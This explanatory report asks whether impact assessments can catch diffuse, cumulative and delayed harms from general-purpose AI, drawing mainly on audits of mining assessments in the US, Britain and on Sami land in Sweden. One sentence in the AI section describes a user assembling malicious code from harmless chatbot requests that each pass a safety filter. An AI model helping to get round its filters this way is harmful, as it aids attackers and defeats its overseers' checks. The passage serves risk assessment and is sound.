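# Can impact assessments capture diffuse and delayed harms from general-purpose AI?

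## What is an impact assessment, and when is a harm diffuse, cumulative or delayed?

An impact assessment is a structured study of the effects that an activity has had, or may have, on people or the environment, and is meant to inform a decision. An ex ante assessment takes place before the activity starts, such as before a government permits a mine or a company releases an AI model. Governments have required impact assessments of mines for decades, and companies with long supply chains also conduct their own. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. Regulators and AI developers now rely on impact assessments to find the harms of these models. Some of those harms are hard to find in advance because they affect many people slightly, add up from many sources or appear only years later.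 Mines cause such harms too, and they have existed long enough for researchers to compare the forecasts with what followed.

### Environmental impact assessment

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of environmental effects that many legal systems require before a project goes ahead. It began in the United States. *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory agency, describes the law of that name as the first federal statute to regulate by "impact statement". Under the U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), as amended up to July of that year, a federal agency must attach a "detailed statement" to any proposal for a major action that would significantly affect the human environment. The statement covers the project's reasonably foreseeable effects, the adverse effects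 that could not be avoided, the alternatives (including doing nothing), the relation between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. Congress had slow damage in mind, since the Act also calls each generation a trustee of the environment for the next.

How much study a project gets depends on an early judgement about the size of its effects. Agencies exclude from review some categories of action that normally have no significant effect. If the agency foresees a significant effect, it must write a full environmental impact statement. If it foresees none, or does not know, it writes a shorter environmental assessment, which ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to write the full statement. The significance threshold is the size an effect must reach before assessors treat it as mattering to the decision, and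 smaller effects are dropped early. Congress also caps the full statement at 150 pages, or 300 for projects of extraordinary complexity, excluding appendices, and normally allows two years for it. An agency choosing the level of review need not commission new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable. Harms that take thirty years to appear are often hard to assess because that research is missing.

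The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that the Act created to advise the president, says in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that the Act requires agencies to consider environmental effects but does not require a particular outcome. In May 2025 the Supreme Court called the Act "a modest procedural requirement" and told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies' reasonable conclusions. An agency may therefore approve a project even if it has studied and disclosed a serious harm.

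### Human rights due diligence

The other tradition begins with companies and the people they affect. In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that John Ruggie, a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, had prepared over six years. They are not legally binding by themselves, according to the United Nations' official guide to them, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), though some governments have since written parts of them into national law. They centre on human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company identifies, acts on, tracks and reports its harms to people's rights. The name is a little misleading, because most business people know "due diligence" as an investigation before signing a contract. The International Council on Mining and Metals, an industry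 body, compares the process in its *Human Rights Due Diligence Guidance* (2023) to the systems a mine uses to manage safety or waste.

The first step is to identify harms through a human rights impact assessment (HRIA). Under the United Nations Principles, assessors typically examine the human rights situation before the activity, where possible, and identify who may suffer from it. They also list the rights at stake and project how the activity could harm those people. The company should, where it can, directly consult rightsholders, the people whose rights the activity may affect. The aim is to understand "specific impacts on specific people". The company should repeat the assessment before a new activity, a product launch or a major change, and periodically after that.

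Next, the company acts on what it found, and its duty depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes a harm must stop. One that contributes to a harm must end its contribution and use its influence over the others involved. The UN guide's example of contributing is a buyer that changes its order at the last minute without moving the deadline, pushing its supplier into breaking labour standards. If the company has done neither, but a business partner has caused harm in connection with its products, the company must use whatever influence it has and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship. This would apply if a clothing supplier, against its contract, passed embroidery to children working at home.

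The third step is to track whether the response works, using indicators and feedback from the people affected. Complaints channels help with this, because a company that looks for patterns in complaints can spot a problem that no single complaint would show. That works only where people know that something has harmed them. The fourth step is to give outsiders enough information to judge the response, in formal reports where the risk to people is severe. ICMM found that companies often mistake risks to people for risks to the business, or commission an assessment and then fail to act on its findings.

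### How assessors rank harms

Few companies can deal with every harm at once, so the UN tells them to start with the most severe. It judges severity by scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale is how grave the harm is, and scope is how many people it affects or will affect. Irremediable character concerns how far anyone could restore those people to a situation at least as good as their situation before the harm. Money counts only to the extent that it can do this. A harm can qualify as severe on one of these criteria alone.

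Under the UN guide, a company ranks human rights harms by severity first and likelihood second. Ordinary risk management weighs the two equally, so a rare disaster may score no higher than a common nuisance. For human rights, low probability does not offset high severity, although it may help to settle the order of work. Nor may a company weigh the cost of preventing a harm against the cost of answering for it afterwards. The company ranks each harm relative to its others and gives higher priority to any that delay would make impossible to repair.

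In principle, this test can account for diffuse and delayed harms. Scope covers everyone the harm reaches, and the guide mentions the delayed effects of environmental damage as an example. But scoring scope requires an estimate of how many people the harm reaches, and for a diffuse harm that number is the hardest one to get. The definition also leaves a gap, because the UN counts an impact on human rights only when an action removes or reduces an individual's ability to enjoy those rights. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from earlier work, in which slight manipulation of political messages could change the result of an election without violating any one voter's rights.

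### Who orders the study, who writes it and who uses it

A government orders an EIA to help it decide whether to permit a project and on what terms, but it need not write the document itself. In the United States, the responsible agency may let the project's sponsor draft it under supervision, provided that the agency independently evaluates the draft and takes responsibility for the contents. When the Department of the Interior removed most of its other rules on the subject in 2026, it kept its provisions for applicants and contractors to prepare these documents.

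A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is usually a company's study of its own operations. *What direction for human rights impact assessments?* (2013), in which two consultants describe five such studies for one mining company, gives a fair picture of early practice. Consultants carried out four of the studies and supported company staff in the fifth. All five covered mines already in operation, although the typical impact assessment is better suited to proposed projects. Managers received the findings and used them to improve the company's systems. Outsiders seldom see such work because companies do much of it under legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications with lawyers confidential.

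At the first mine, the consultants gave every human right equal attention, which took more time than they had in the field and overwhelmed the client. After that, they focused on the most important harms, judging by how often an issue appeared in their sources, how severe it was and how much control the company had over it. This is a sensible way to ration fieldwork, but it favours harms that people have already noticed.

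### General-purpose AI

Assessors of a mine can walk the site, sample the river and count the households downstream, but a provider, the company that develops and supplies an AI model, releases a product whose uses other people will choose. Deployers, the organisations that put the model to use in particular settings, may build it into a tutoring service, a hospital's record system or a programming tool, and their customers then find purposes the deployer never planned. People also combine models with other software. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide from a consultancy on responsible business, describes a user who asks a chatbot for several harmless pieces of code, none of which would trigger a safety filter, and assembles them elsewhere into a malicious program. A list of uses that a provider draws up before release will therefore miss many that matter,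 and it will go out of date as people connect the model to new tools.

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact because of their reach or their effects on such things as public health or fundamental rights, and can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on them. Uuk and colleagues searched the academic literature for such risks, selected 86 of 1,781 documents, and sorted the risks into 13 categories, including discrimination, economic disruption and loss of control over AI systems. They concluded that these risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. They recorded how scholars describe the risks but did not judge how plausible each one is.

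### Three kinds of harm

A diffuse harm falls on many people and affects each of them slightly or rarely, so its size can't be judged from any single case. On a windy day, dust from a mine's haul roads may cause a few extra asthma attacks across a town, and no doctor can tell which ones the dust caused. For an AI example with invented figures, suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations before release has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If the public holds 100 million conversations with the chatbot each week, it gives the advice about 1,000 times a week.

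A cumulative harm arises when the effects of several activities, or of one repeated activity, add up or interact. If regulators treat a loss of less than 5% of a river's dry-season flow as insignificant, eight mines that each take 4% would all pass, though together they take 32%. For AI, BSR gives the example of an image generator that reproduces a demeaning gender stereotype. One such picture does little damage, but if the tool produces them consistently and many people keep seeing them, the effect grows and may, in BSR's view, contribute to a rise in gender-based violence.

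American regulators gave cumulative impact a legal definition in 1978. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defined it as the impact of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever undertakes them, and stated that it can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, part of a US government handbook, suggests that the most devastating environmental effects may result from such actions. It cites a 1994 federal review which found that the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

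A delayed harm appears long after the activity that causes it begins, sometimes after that activity has ended. When miners expose rock that contains sulphide minerals, air and water can react with the sulphide to form acid, which dissolves metals and carries them into streams. The drainage may start years after the digging and continue long after the mine has closed. Similarly, an AI model could write software with a flaw that goes unnoticed in a hospital's systems until an attacker finds it years later.

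US rules on how far agencies must consider cumulative and delayed harms have changed with each recent administration. In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality repealed the definition of cumulative impact and told agencies, in a rule printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), to generally disregard effects "remote in time". It restored the definition in 2022. In February 2025 it revoked all its regulations under the Act, a step that became final in January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. In February 2026 the Interior Department removed its own requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). The Act's own language about foreseeable effects and long-term productivity is still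 in force.

The three properties often occur together, which makes it easy to treat them as one. They are separate, as a few cases show.

| Case | Diffuse | Cumulative | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra asthma attacks across a town on a dusty day | Yes | No | No |
| Rare dangerous answers from a chatbot | Yes | No | No |
| Eight mines draining the river that one fishing village depends on | No | Yes | No |
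| Collapse of a mine's waste dam decades after construction | No | No | Yes |
| Attack on one hospital through an old flaw in AI-written code | No | No | Yes |
| Stereotyped images that shift attitudes over a generation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The collapse of a tailings dam is a clear example of a harm that is delayed but not diffuse. Mines store the wet waste from ore processing, known as tailings, behind embankments that may stand for thirty years and then fail in minutes. The harm comes late, but it falls on the people of one valley, and an engineer could have mapped the flood's path before construction began. Foreseeing such a collapse would show that an assessor can look far ahead, but it would be little evidence that they could find a diffuse harm such as a slight rise in asthma. The categories do blur, since a company may raise a dam wall many times and add to the load each time, but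 the collapse is still one event with identifiable victims.

### What counts as catching a harm

An assessment fully captures a harm only if the assessors name it and estimate its size, someone changes a decision as a result, and someone later checks the estimate against what happened. Most assessments include some of these steps for most harms.

Acid drainage from a mine illustrates each part of an impact assessment. To name the harm, assessors must state that this rock may turn this stream acid; a heading on "water quality" is not enough. To estimate its size, they need a baseline, meaning the conditions before the activity, which here is the stream's chemistry before mining. They also need to estimate how much acid will form, from when and for how long. The assessment changes the decision if it leads the government to refuse the permit, or the company to adopt a mitigation (a measure meant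 to prevent or reduce the harm) that it would not have adopted anyway. A lining under the waste rock counts only if the forecast prompted it, so it does not count if every mine in the district has one. The last part is follow-up, in which monitoring after approval is compared with the prediction and the company changes the activity in response.

Predictions are harder to check when a mitigation succeeds. If the mine's lining holds and the stream stays clean, the original warning may still have been right. A fair check compares the outcome with the prediction for the lined mine.

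This test is stricter than either tradition. A US agency can meet its duty under the 1969 Act without changing its decision. The UN's four steps come closer because they include acting and tracking, but a company following them tracks whether its response is working, which it can do without revisiting its first estimate. An assessment that passes only part of the test still has some use, because people downstream can hold the company to account for a harm it has named publicly.

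## Did the harms predicted before mines opened match those that followed?

Few people have checked whether the forecasts in a mine's impact assessment came true. Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006) made the first systematic attempt for American metal mines, more than 35 years after Congress began to require the forecasts. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* checks the water forecasts for 25 mines against samples taken while those mines were operating. The team found no earlier document that made this comparison.

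### Water at 25 American mines

James Kuipers, a mining engineer, and Ann Maest, a geochemist, began with 183 large mines that had produced gold, silver, copper and other metals since 1975. The 1969 Act or a state equivalent required environmental review for 137 of them. No single archive held the review documents, and the team spent about 16 months obtaining 104 of them, covering 71 mines. From those 71 they chose 25 in seven states, looking for mines with water records they could obtain and a mix of climates, metals, mining methods and distances to water.

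For each mine, they recorded the predicted effects on water both without any pollution prevention and with the planned mitigation in place. They then looked for breaches, meaning samples in which mining had pushed a contaminant above a water-quality standard.

Mining had caused breaches of water quality standards at 19 of the 25 mines, in surface water, groundwater or both. Two more mines had readings above the standards that may have been natural. Among the 19, metals such as copper, cadmium and lead exceeded the standards or were rising at 12 mines, arsenic at 11, and cyanide, which mines use to extract gold, at ten.

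| | Mines where mining caused breaches | Of these, assessors had forecast low impact without mitigation | Of these, assessors had forecast low impact with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface water | 15 of 25 | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Groundwater | 13 of 25 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

So where streams became polluted, assessors had usually forecast that mitigation would keep them clean. The contrast between the two right-hand columns is a little weaker than it looks, because some assessors didn't forecast the impact without mitigation. In the first assessment of each of the 15 mines with surface-water breaches, assessors forecast moderate or high impact without mitigation at six mines and low impact at four, and gave no such forecast at five. After accounting for mitigation, only the assessors of the McLaughlin mine in California warned of trouble, and even they forecast a low potential for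 acid drainage, which later developed there.

Predictions were least accurate for acid drainage, which developed at nine of the 25 mines. In the first assessments, assessors forecast a low potential for it at five of the nine and gave no information at three, so eight had no warning. At the ninth, Greens Creek in Alaska, they forecast a moderate potential and later a low one for an additional waste-rock site.

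Eighteen of the 25 mines had a forecast of low acid drainage potential in at least one assessment, and six of them developed acid drainage. That is a third, compared with 36% of all 25 mines. The sample is too small for certainty, but among these mines a forecast of low potential gave regulators almost no indication of whether acid would form. Later assessments raised the estimate to moderate or high at four of the nine mines that developed acid drainage, in some cases only after the water had already deteriorated.

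The study has weaknesses, most of which Kuipers and colleagues acknowledge. EARTHWORKS, a non-profit that works to protect communities from mining damage, made the publication possible. The 25 mines are not a random sample, and mines with known problems tend to have more water records. The team tried to correct for this by including mines with no notable impact, but California and Montana are still overrepresented and copper mines underrepresented. Counting breaches also hides differences in severity. The Lone Tree mine in Nevada, which mostly complied with its permit to discharge into the Humboldt River but sometimes exceeded it, appears in the same column as Zortman and Landusky in Montana, where acid drainage reached the streams.

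Other features of the study probably lower the count. The figure of 15 in 25 counts three mines with no surface-water data as having no breach. Acid can also take years to appear, so some mines that were clean in 2006 may have polluted later. Choosing mines with plentiful records would raise the number of breaches, so the 76% breach rate is not a safe estimate for all American mines. The gap between forecast and outcome at the mines that did pollute is more reliable, because choosing mines this way would not make their forecasts any worse.

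### Why forecasts that left out mitigation came closer

A forecast without mitigation depends mostly on how much acid the rock can form, how much acid-neutralising mineral it contains, and how far it is to the nearest stream or groundwater. Laboratory tests and a decent survey can partly establish these. A forecast with mitigation also depends on how well a liner, a drain or a layer of crushed limestone will perform, possibly for decades. None of the companies at the 25 mines had tested that performance in the laboratory or the field. As far as Kuipers and colleagues could tell, the assessors relied on unstated assumptions or their own professional judgement.

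Those assumptions were often wrong. Mitigation failed at 16 of the 25 mines. At nine, a liner leaked, an embankment failed or tailings spilled. At four, blending acid-forming rock with other rock, or keeping it separate, did not work. Mistakes about the chemistry of the rock contributed at 11 mines and mistakes about the movement of water at six. Some mines had more than one kind of error.

Twin Creeks, a gold mine in Nevada, is a typical case. Tests had shown that seepage from the tailings could contaminate groundwater if the protective measures failed. The company planned liners, drains beneath the tailings, collection ponds and pumps to return any seepage, and the assessors forecast that groundwater would stay clean. In 1995 a monitoring well detected cyanide. Wells that the company later drilled near the tailings found arsenic, mercury and other contaminants at levels exceeding the standards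 in the ground above the main water table. The assessors had identified this harm and understood how it would happen, but they wrongly treated the protective measures as certain to work.

However, the more pessimistic forecasts look better partly because Kuipers and colleagues compared forecasts among mines that had breaches, where any pessimistic forecast will look good. At all seven mines without surface water breaches, the forecast of low impact with mitigation had held so far, though three of these mines were in the California desert, with little water nearby to pollute. More importantly, nearly every assessment forecast acceptable water once mitigation was in place, so these forecasts can't help a regulator tell a safe mine from a dangerous one.

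A crude rule based on location and geology seems to have predicted water pollution better than the detailed forecasts did. Thirteen mines were close to surface water or discharged into it, and also had a moderate or high potential for acid or for leaching other contaminants. Eleven of them (85%) breached surface-water standards, compared with 60% of all 25 mines. Assessors had forecast that ten of those 11 would meet the standards. The rule benefits from some hindsight, because the team used the highest potential recorded in any assessment of a mine, including later ones.

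*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*, a later conference summary by Maest and Kuipers, concludes that the engineering has to improve. Better liners would help, but assessors would still have to say how often those liners fail, and evidence from other countries suggests that assessors rarely do.

Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, read 68 recent assessments of large projects, including mines, from seven countries. In about 13 of them, the assessors rated the same harms before and after mitigation. Of the 447 harms that they first rated significant and proposed to mitigate, they rated 425 as no longer significant after mitigation. None of the 68 documents included both an assessment of how well the measures would work and an estimate of the uncertainty. Some wording was non-committal,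 such as a promise to take a measure "where feasible".

Singh and colleagues did not check what happened afterwards, so some of the 425 judgements may have been sound. Their evidence is stronger on how much time the assessments covered. Of the nine assessments they examined for mines with a risk of acid drainage, most stopped between zero and four years after the mine was due to close. Published studies have recorded acid drainage decades and even centuries after closure. Only one assessment, for a mine in British Columbia, covered a comparable period. If a treatment plant at one of the other eight mines failed ten years after closure, that would not contradict the mine's assessment.

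### The approval incentive

Kuipers and colleagues attribute the large number of favourable forecasts to the rules for approving mines. An agency generally could not approve a mine if the assessors predicted that it would breach water-quality standards even after mitigation. There were exceptions, such as for water in the pit itself in states that do not regulate it.

An approval rule of this kind would produce disappointing results even if every assessor were honest, though some may also understate the harm to please whoever wants the mine. Suppose that ten proposed mines would each pollute a stream slightly beyond the legal limit, and that honest assessors' errors fall on either side equally often. Five forecasts come out above the limit and five below. The agency approves the five mines with forecasts below the limit, and all five then breach it. A later audit of those mines would find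 every forecast too optimistic.

The 25 case studies can't separate the two explanations, because they include only approved mines. Either way, a forecast just inside the limit deserves more suspicion from regulators than its margin of error alone would justify. Kuipers and colleagues recommend that agencies use the forecast without mitigation to decide how closely to examine a proposed mine. That would reduce the incentive to be optimistic about liners, at least when an agency is choosing between a full study and a short one.

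Companies also forecast jobs and taxes, and here too a more favorable forecast makes approval more likely. Officials often reason that a mine's economic benefits outweigh its harms, such as those to an endangered species, so overstated benefits can lead them to accept real harm. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited three coal mines in the critical habitat of endangered caribou in British Columbia. According to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*, the mines produced 59% of the jobs and 34% of the tax revenue their owners had predicted for 1999 to 2019. The province's mining association replied that the information was outdated and did not portray the mines accurately.

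A later, larger audit, *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024), covers 27 British Columbia mines that were approved from 1995 onwards and were due to open by 2022. Thirteen had never operated. Where there were enough data to compare, production was 77% below forecast, employment 82% below and tax revenue 100% below.

These numbers need careful interpretation as evidence about harm. The auditors entered zero for each year that a mine opened late and stopped counting at its forecast closing date, even if it kept producing. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from mines that were not running, and a mine that has not been dug does not pollute rivers. Temporary closures are worse, because wages and most tax payments stop while the exposed rock goes on reacting with air and water. Eleven of the 27 mines had closed temporarily at some point, for an average of nine years.

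Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey (2025), in *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector*, found that no government agency or ministry in British Columbia systematically checks how much of the promised benefit mines deliver.

### Why audits of other projects look better

Auditors have also checked the forecasts for roads, power stations and other developments, and at first sight their results are more encouraging than those for mines. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, describes the evidence as a handful of studies with mixed results. It says assessors rarely miss an effect altogether but often overestimate or underestimate it.

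The largest of these audits with available figures comes from Britain. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and document searches to check 865 predictions for 28 projects that had received planning permission. They could test only 488 (56%) of the predictions, of which 383 (79%) were accurate or nearly accurate and 105 were inaccurate. Only six unpredicted effects had occurred.

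The 79% figure leaves out 377 predictions that Wood and colleagues could not test, mainly because of missing data, vague wording or timing. They could confirm 44% of all 865 predictions. If every untestable prediction was right, the share would be 88%, so the true figure lies somewhere between 44% and 88%.

American auditors met the same problem in the 1980s, when they checked 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements. Few were clearly wrong, but only 30% were close to the outcome without qualification, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were so vague. A hypothetical forecast of "some effect on local wells" would count as accurate whether one well turned slightly salty or twenty became undrinkable. The share of accurate forecasts was 30% or nearly 60%, depending on whether the vague ones are included.

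An audit in Australia found an average accuracy of 44%. This matches the British figure only by coincidence, because the Australian audit averaged how close the predictions came, while the British 44% is the share of predictions that passed a test. If assessors forecast 10 tonnes of dust and the site produced 20, the Australian method might score the forecast at 50%, while a pass-or-fail audit would record a miss.

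Finnish researchers used an even looser standard. They looked at eight road projects with monitoring results and found that the predictions were usually right, but many of the predictions covered only whether an effect would be good or bad, not its size. Even so, one community benefited where the assessors had expected harm, and several expected harms did not appear.

Much of the disagreement comes from predictions that were vague or that nobody could test. The British audit's result changes by 44 percentage points depending on how untestable predictions are treated, and the American audit's changes by almost 30 depending on how vague forecasts are treated. The strict results for the two countries, 44% and 30%, are only 14 points apart. The rest of the disagreement comes from differences in scoring and in the projects themselves, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

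This also helps to reconcile the general audits with the results for mines. Most of the American mine assessments would have done fairly well by the Finnish standard, because the assessors usually named water pollution as a possible effect, but they misjudged its size. Kuipers and colleagues could catch these errors because water standards are numerical and mines have to take samples. Similar errors would have gone unnoticed in a forecast about landscape or community life.

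The Flambeau copper mine in Wisconsin is an unusually clear example because its assessors gave figures. In 1990 they used a model to forecast the chemistry of the water that would collect in the pit once the company had refilled it. Later measurements were up to 45 times the forecast for copper, 70 times for manganese and 30 times for iron, but only 1.25 times for sulphate. The assessors also predicted that the nearby river would dilute any pollution to undetectable levels. Monitoring showed no change in the river, so that forecast appears to have held. However, the Great Lakes Indian Fish and Wildlife Commission, a tribal body, pointed out that the downstream sampling point was above the place where some of the mine's water entered the river, and that the company had changed the list of substances it measured after mining ended. The river forecast was also vaguer than the pit forecast, and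 it can't be confirmed or refuted.

For diffuse and delayed harms, the predictions that these audits left untested matter most. An audit carried out after five years cannot test a prediction about an effect due in thirty, nor can it test one about an effect spread thinly over a large population if nobody has collected the data. The British figure of 79% is therefore a fair measure of how well assessors predict effects that appear soon and are already being measured, but it is little evidence of how well they predict diffuse or delayed ones.

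### Harms that reindeer herders saw

Auditors who start from a list of predictions will mostly learn about the effects on that list. To find effects that are not on it, someone has to ask the people who live with the mine. The best recent example concerns the Sami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and north-west Russia, whose homeland contains most of Sweden's working metal mines. Some Sami communities have the right to herd reindeer across large areas, and they move the animals between seasonal pastures.

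Del Duca, Abril and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Gaps about Mining Impacts on Sami Lands*, worked with three of these communities. They found 391 predicted impacts in 11 environmental impact assessments written between 2001 and 2016 for Swedish mining projects. They compared these with 17 kinds of harm that the herders had described from their own experience in 2019 and 2020. Only 68 of the predictions, or 17%, concerned reindeer herding.

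Of those 68 predictions, 57% concerned direct effects on the land and the animals, 25% the herders' economy and 18% social and cultural life. The assessors most often predicted stress to the reindeer, followed by extra work for the herders and the destruction of cultural relics and sacred sites.

Seven of the herders' 17 kinds of harm came up once or not at all in the 11 assessments:

- lower income for herders
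- higher costs for equipment such as fences, helicopters and snow scooters
- the cost of feeding reindeer artificially in winter
- lower slaughter weights
- the loss of traditional knowledge of the land
- fewer chances for young people to take up herding
- harassment, including threats of violence and the killing of reindeer

Most of the unpredicted harms follow from something the assessors did predict. For example, a mine blocks a migration route, so the herd scatters. The herders then spend more on fuel and fodder to keep it together, and their income falls. If that continues, their children may choose other work, and knowledge of the pastures is lost. The assessors usually described the first step or two. The later steps are delayed and cumulative, and in any one year each may be small enough to look like an ordinary bad season.

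Del Duca and colleagues argue that the gap is an injustice, because companies and officials have not treated the herders' knowledge as real evidence. Their data fit that explanation, but the gap could also come from Swedish law, which requires an environmental assessment for a mine but not a social one. A consultant who left out young people's prospects may have been following the terms of the job. They acknowledge that an environmental assessment is likely to concentrate on physical effects. The two explanations could both be true, because the decision not to require a social assessment may itself reflect disregard for the herders' knowledge. Published research would not have filled the gap either. When the team began its work in 2018, there were 585 studies of mining impacts in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Russia. Nine mentioned Sami herding communities, and none measured the effects on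 the Sami.

The 11 assessments and the herders' accounts do not match mine for mine, so comparing them cannot show that any particular forecast was wrong. The comparison covers the kinds of harm, not how large each harm was. The assessments also span 15 years in which legal requirements changed, and three communities cannot speak for all Sami, many of whom do not belong to a herding community.

In the British audit, Wood and colleagues found only six unpredicted effects across 28 projects, which suggests that assessors rarely overlook a harm. The study of 11 Swedish assessments, despite its limits, found that seven of the 17 harms that herders considered important were almost entirely absent from them. Some of the difference must come from the projects, since a British planning scheme seldom cuts across a migration route, and some probably comes from who drew up the list of harms to look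 for.

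## Why do mining assessments rarely count cumulative effects?

Reindeer herders lose pasture to mines, roads, wind farms and forestry, but assessors usually study one project at a time. In a hypothetical herding district, twelve companies each propose a project that would take 3% of the pasture. The regulator treats any loss under 5% as insignificant, so all twelve projects pass. Together they take 36% of the pasture and leave 64%, but the herd needs 75%.

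The first eight projects leave 76% of the pasture, which is just enough for the herd, and the ninth leaves 73%, which is too little. But the ninth company's assessment looks the same as the first's. Measuring each loss against the remaining pasture instead of the original area makes no difference. By the twelfth application 67% remains, and a loss of 3 points out of 67 is about 4.5%, still under the threshold. Every assessor could be right about their own project and the herd would still run short of food. To see the problem, someone has to add up the losses and compare the total with what the herd needs.

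### What 56 Swedish applications contained

In *Do voluntary corporate actions improve cumulative effects assessment?*, Larsen, Österlin and Guia (2018) checked whether the assessments behind 56 applications to mine on Sami land in Sweden counted cumulative effects. The applications date from 1999 to 2016, and all were for a mining concession, the first of two permits that a Swedish mine needs. The government had granted 47 of them and nine were pending. For each assessment, the team examined how the assessors had worked, which impacts they had identified, and whether they had analysed the consequences for the herders.

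The assessors used the concept of cumulative effects in 23 of the 56 applications (41%) but never cited a standard definition. In 21 (38%), they briefly mentioned that the mine's effects might combine with those of other projects. They wrote two sentences about how the planned Laver mine, which would be Sweden's largest open-pit copper mine, might interact with a nearby wind farm of 1,101 turbines.

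The assessors were also vague about each mine's own effects. They gave some figure for direct impacts, such as hectares of lost pasture, in 11 applications, and for indirect impacts in two. Reindeer avoid noise and traffic, and researchers have estimated that a mine can disturb herds up to 14 km away. The assessors acknowledged a possible disturbance zone in 20 applications but estimated its extent in only four. Even so, the companies proposed mitigation or compensation in 34 applications to keep the harm from being significant. Most often they offered to plan their transport around the reindeer, and in four cases they suggested other work for the herders. Larsen and colleagues point out that it is hard to know which measures will work without first understanding the impacts.

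The main aim was to find out whether companies that did more than the law required also did better on cumulative effects. For 23 applications, the company had reported some contact with the affected Sami communities and had included a separate section on them. Neither was compulsory at this stage. (It is a coincidence that this group is the same size as the group that used the concept of cumulative effects.)

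| What the assessors did | Applications, of the 23 with extra voluntary work |
|---|---|
| Used the concept of cumulative effects | 20 (87%) |
| Noted other projects nearby | 19 (83%) |
| Mentioned the effects of those projects | 19 (83%) |
| Considered how the effects might interact | 12 (52%) |
| Estimated how large the combined effects would be | 0 |
| Explained how they had made such an estimate | 0 |

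The companies that did extra work were much more likely to use the concept of cumulative effects, which appeared in only three of the other 33 applications. But none of the 23 assessments contained the figure a regulator would need to spot the problem in the invented herding district. Larsen and colleagues call the improvement cosmetic, which seems fair for the last two rows of the table but a little harsh for the fourth.

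Larsen and colleagues judged the quality of the assessments by their methods and the kinds of information they contained. They did not compare any forecast with what later happened to a herd. The combined effects at some of these mines may have been small, but the study found that readers could not have determined this from the documents.

Companies sometimes attached one assessment to two or three related applications, and the team counted it each time. The 23 applications in the table therefore rest on 17 separate documents, which makes the percentages less precise than they look but doesn't affect the zeros. The team also read only first-stage documents, and some companies may have done better in the second stage. Swedish law hardly required cumulative assessment in those years. The Environmental Code has included cumulative effects in its definition of environmental impacts since January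 2018, and all 56 applications predate that change.

### Why nobody adds up the total

Larsen, Raitio and colleagues (2017), in *Sami-state collaboration in the governance of cumulative effects assessment*, asked the officials who handle permits why assessments rarely count cumulative effects. In May 2015 they held a two-day workshop with 24 people, including civil servants from the mining, energy, forestry and environmental authorities, Sami representatives and researchers. Each authority considered fictional applications for a mine and a wind farm on the land of a real herding community, Vilhelmina norra, and explained what kept it from considering cumulative effects. The organisers included the national Sami association and the community itself, so the setting was not neutral. But most of the officials were describing failings in their own system, which makes their account more credible.

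**Permits come in pieces.** The Swedish authorities consider a mine's effects on herding at the concession stage, where they have historically looked only at the mine site. Roads, power lines and other infrastructure come up in the environmental permit, after the authorities have already dealt with the question of herding. A road that blocks a migration route may therefore do more harm than the pit and still play no part in the decision about herding. In February 2016, Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court challenged this separation. There are similar gaps between industries. Forestry takes place across most of the lowland forest where reindeer find lichen in winter, but neither Sweden nor Finland requires any impact assessment for it, according to Rosqvist, Heikkinen and colleagues, in *How Should Impacts Be Assessed?*

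**The baseline already contains past damage.** Assessors usually measure a new project against the land as it is today. This is reasonable for finding out what the project would add, but it treats every earlier loss as normal. Researchers and herders mapped Vilhelmina norra's winter pasture and found that other land uses already occupied or potentially disturbed 54% of it. A new mine that took 3% of this pasture would do more damage than the same mine on untouched land, because the herders would have fewer places to move their animals. An assessor who describes only the 3% leaves this out. An older baseline would help only if someone decided how far back to go, and large-scale mining in northern Sweden began in the nineteenth century.

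**The company controls the study.** In Sweden, the company that wants the permit is responsible for the assessment and typically hires a consultancy to write it. A consultant who shows that a district has no pasture to spare gives the authority a reason to refuse the client's permit. Civil servants at the workshop said companies did not always want to disclose information, even when the authorities asked for more.

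The Semisjaur-Njarg herding community disagreed with the mining company Boliden's assessment of the proposed Laver mine and produced its own with help from scientists. The community mapped every existing intrusion on its winter pasture, then compared futures with and without the mine. It found that without the mine, forestry and predators would still put pressure on the herd, but the community would have a chance to adapt. With the mine, it would lose 46 square kilometres inside the fence, and large areas outside would become useless because the reindeer could no longer move between them. The community concluded that traditional herding there would end. Boliden dismissed the analysis as "subjective and thus invalid". The herders also had an interest in the outcome, and their forecast will remain untested unless the mine is built. But their method did address cumulative effects, which the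 company's assessors had covered in two sentences.

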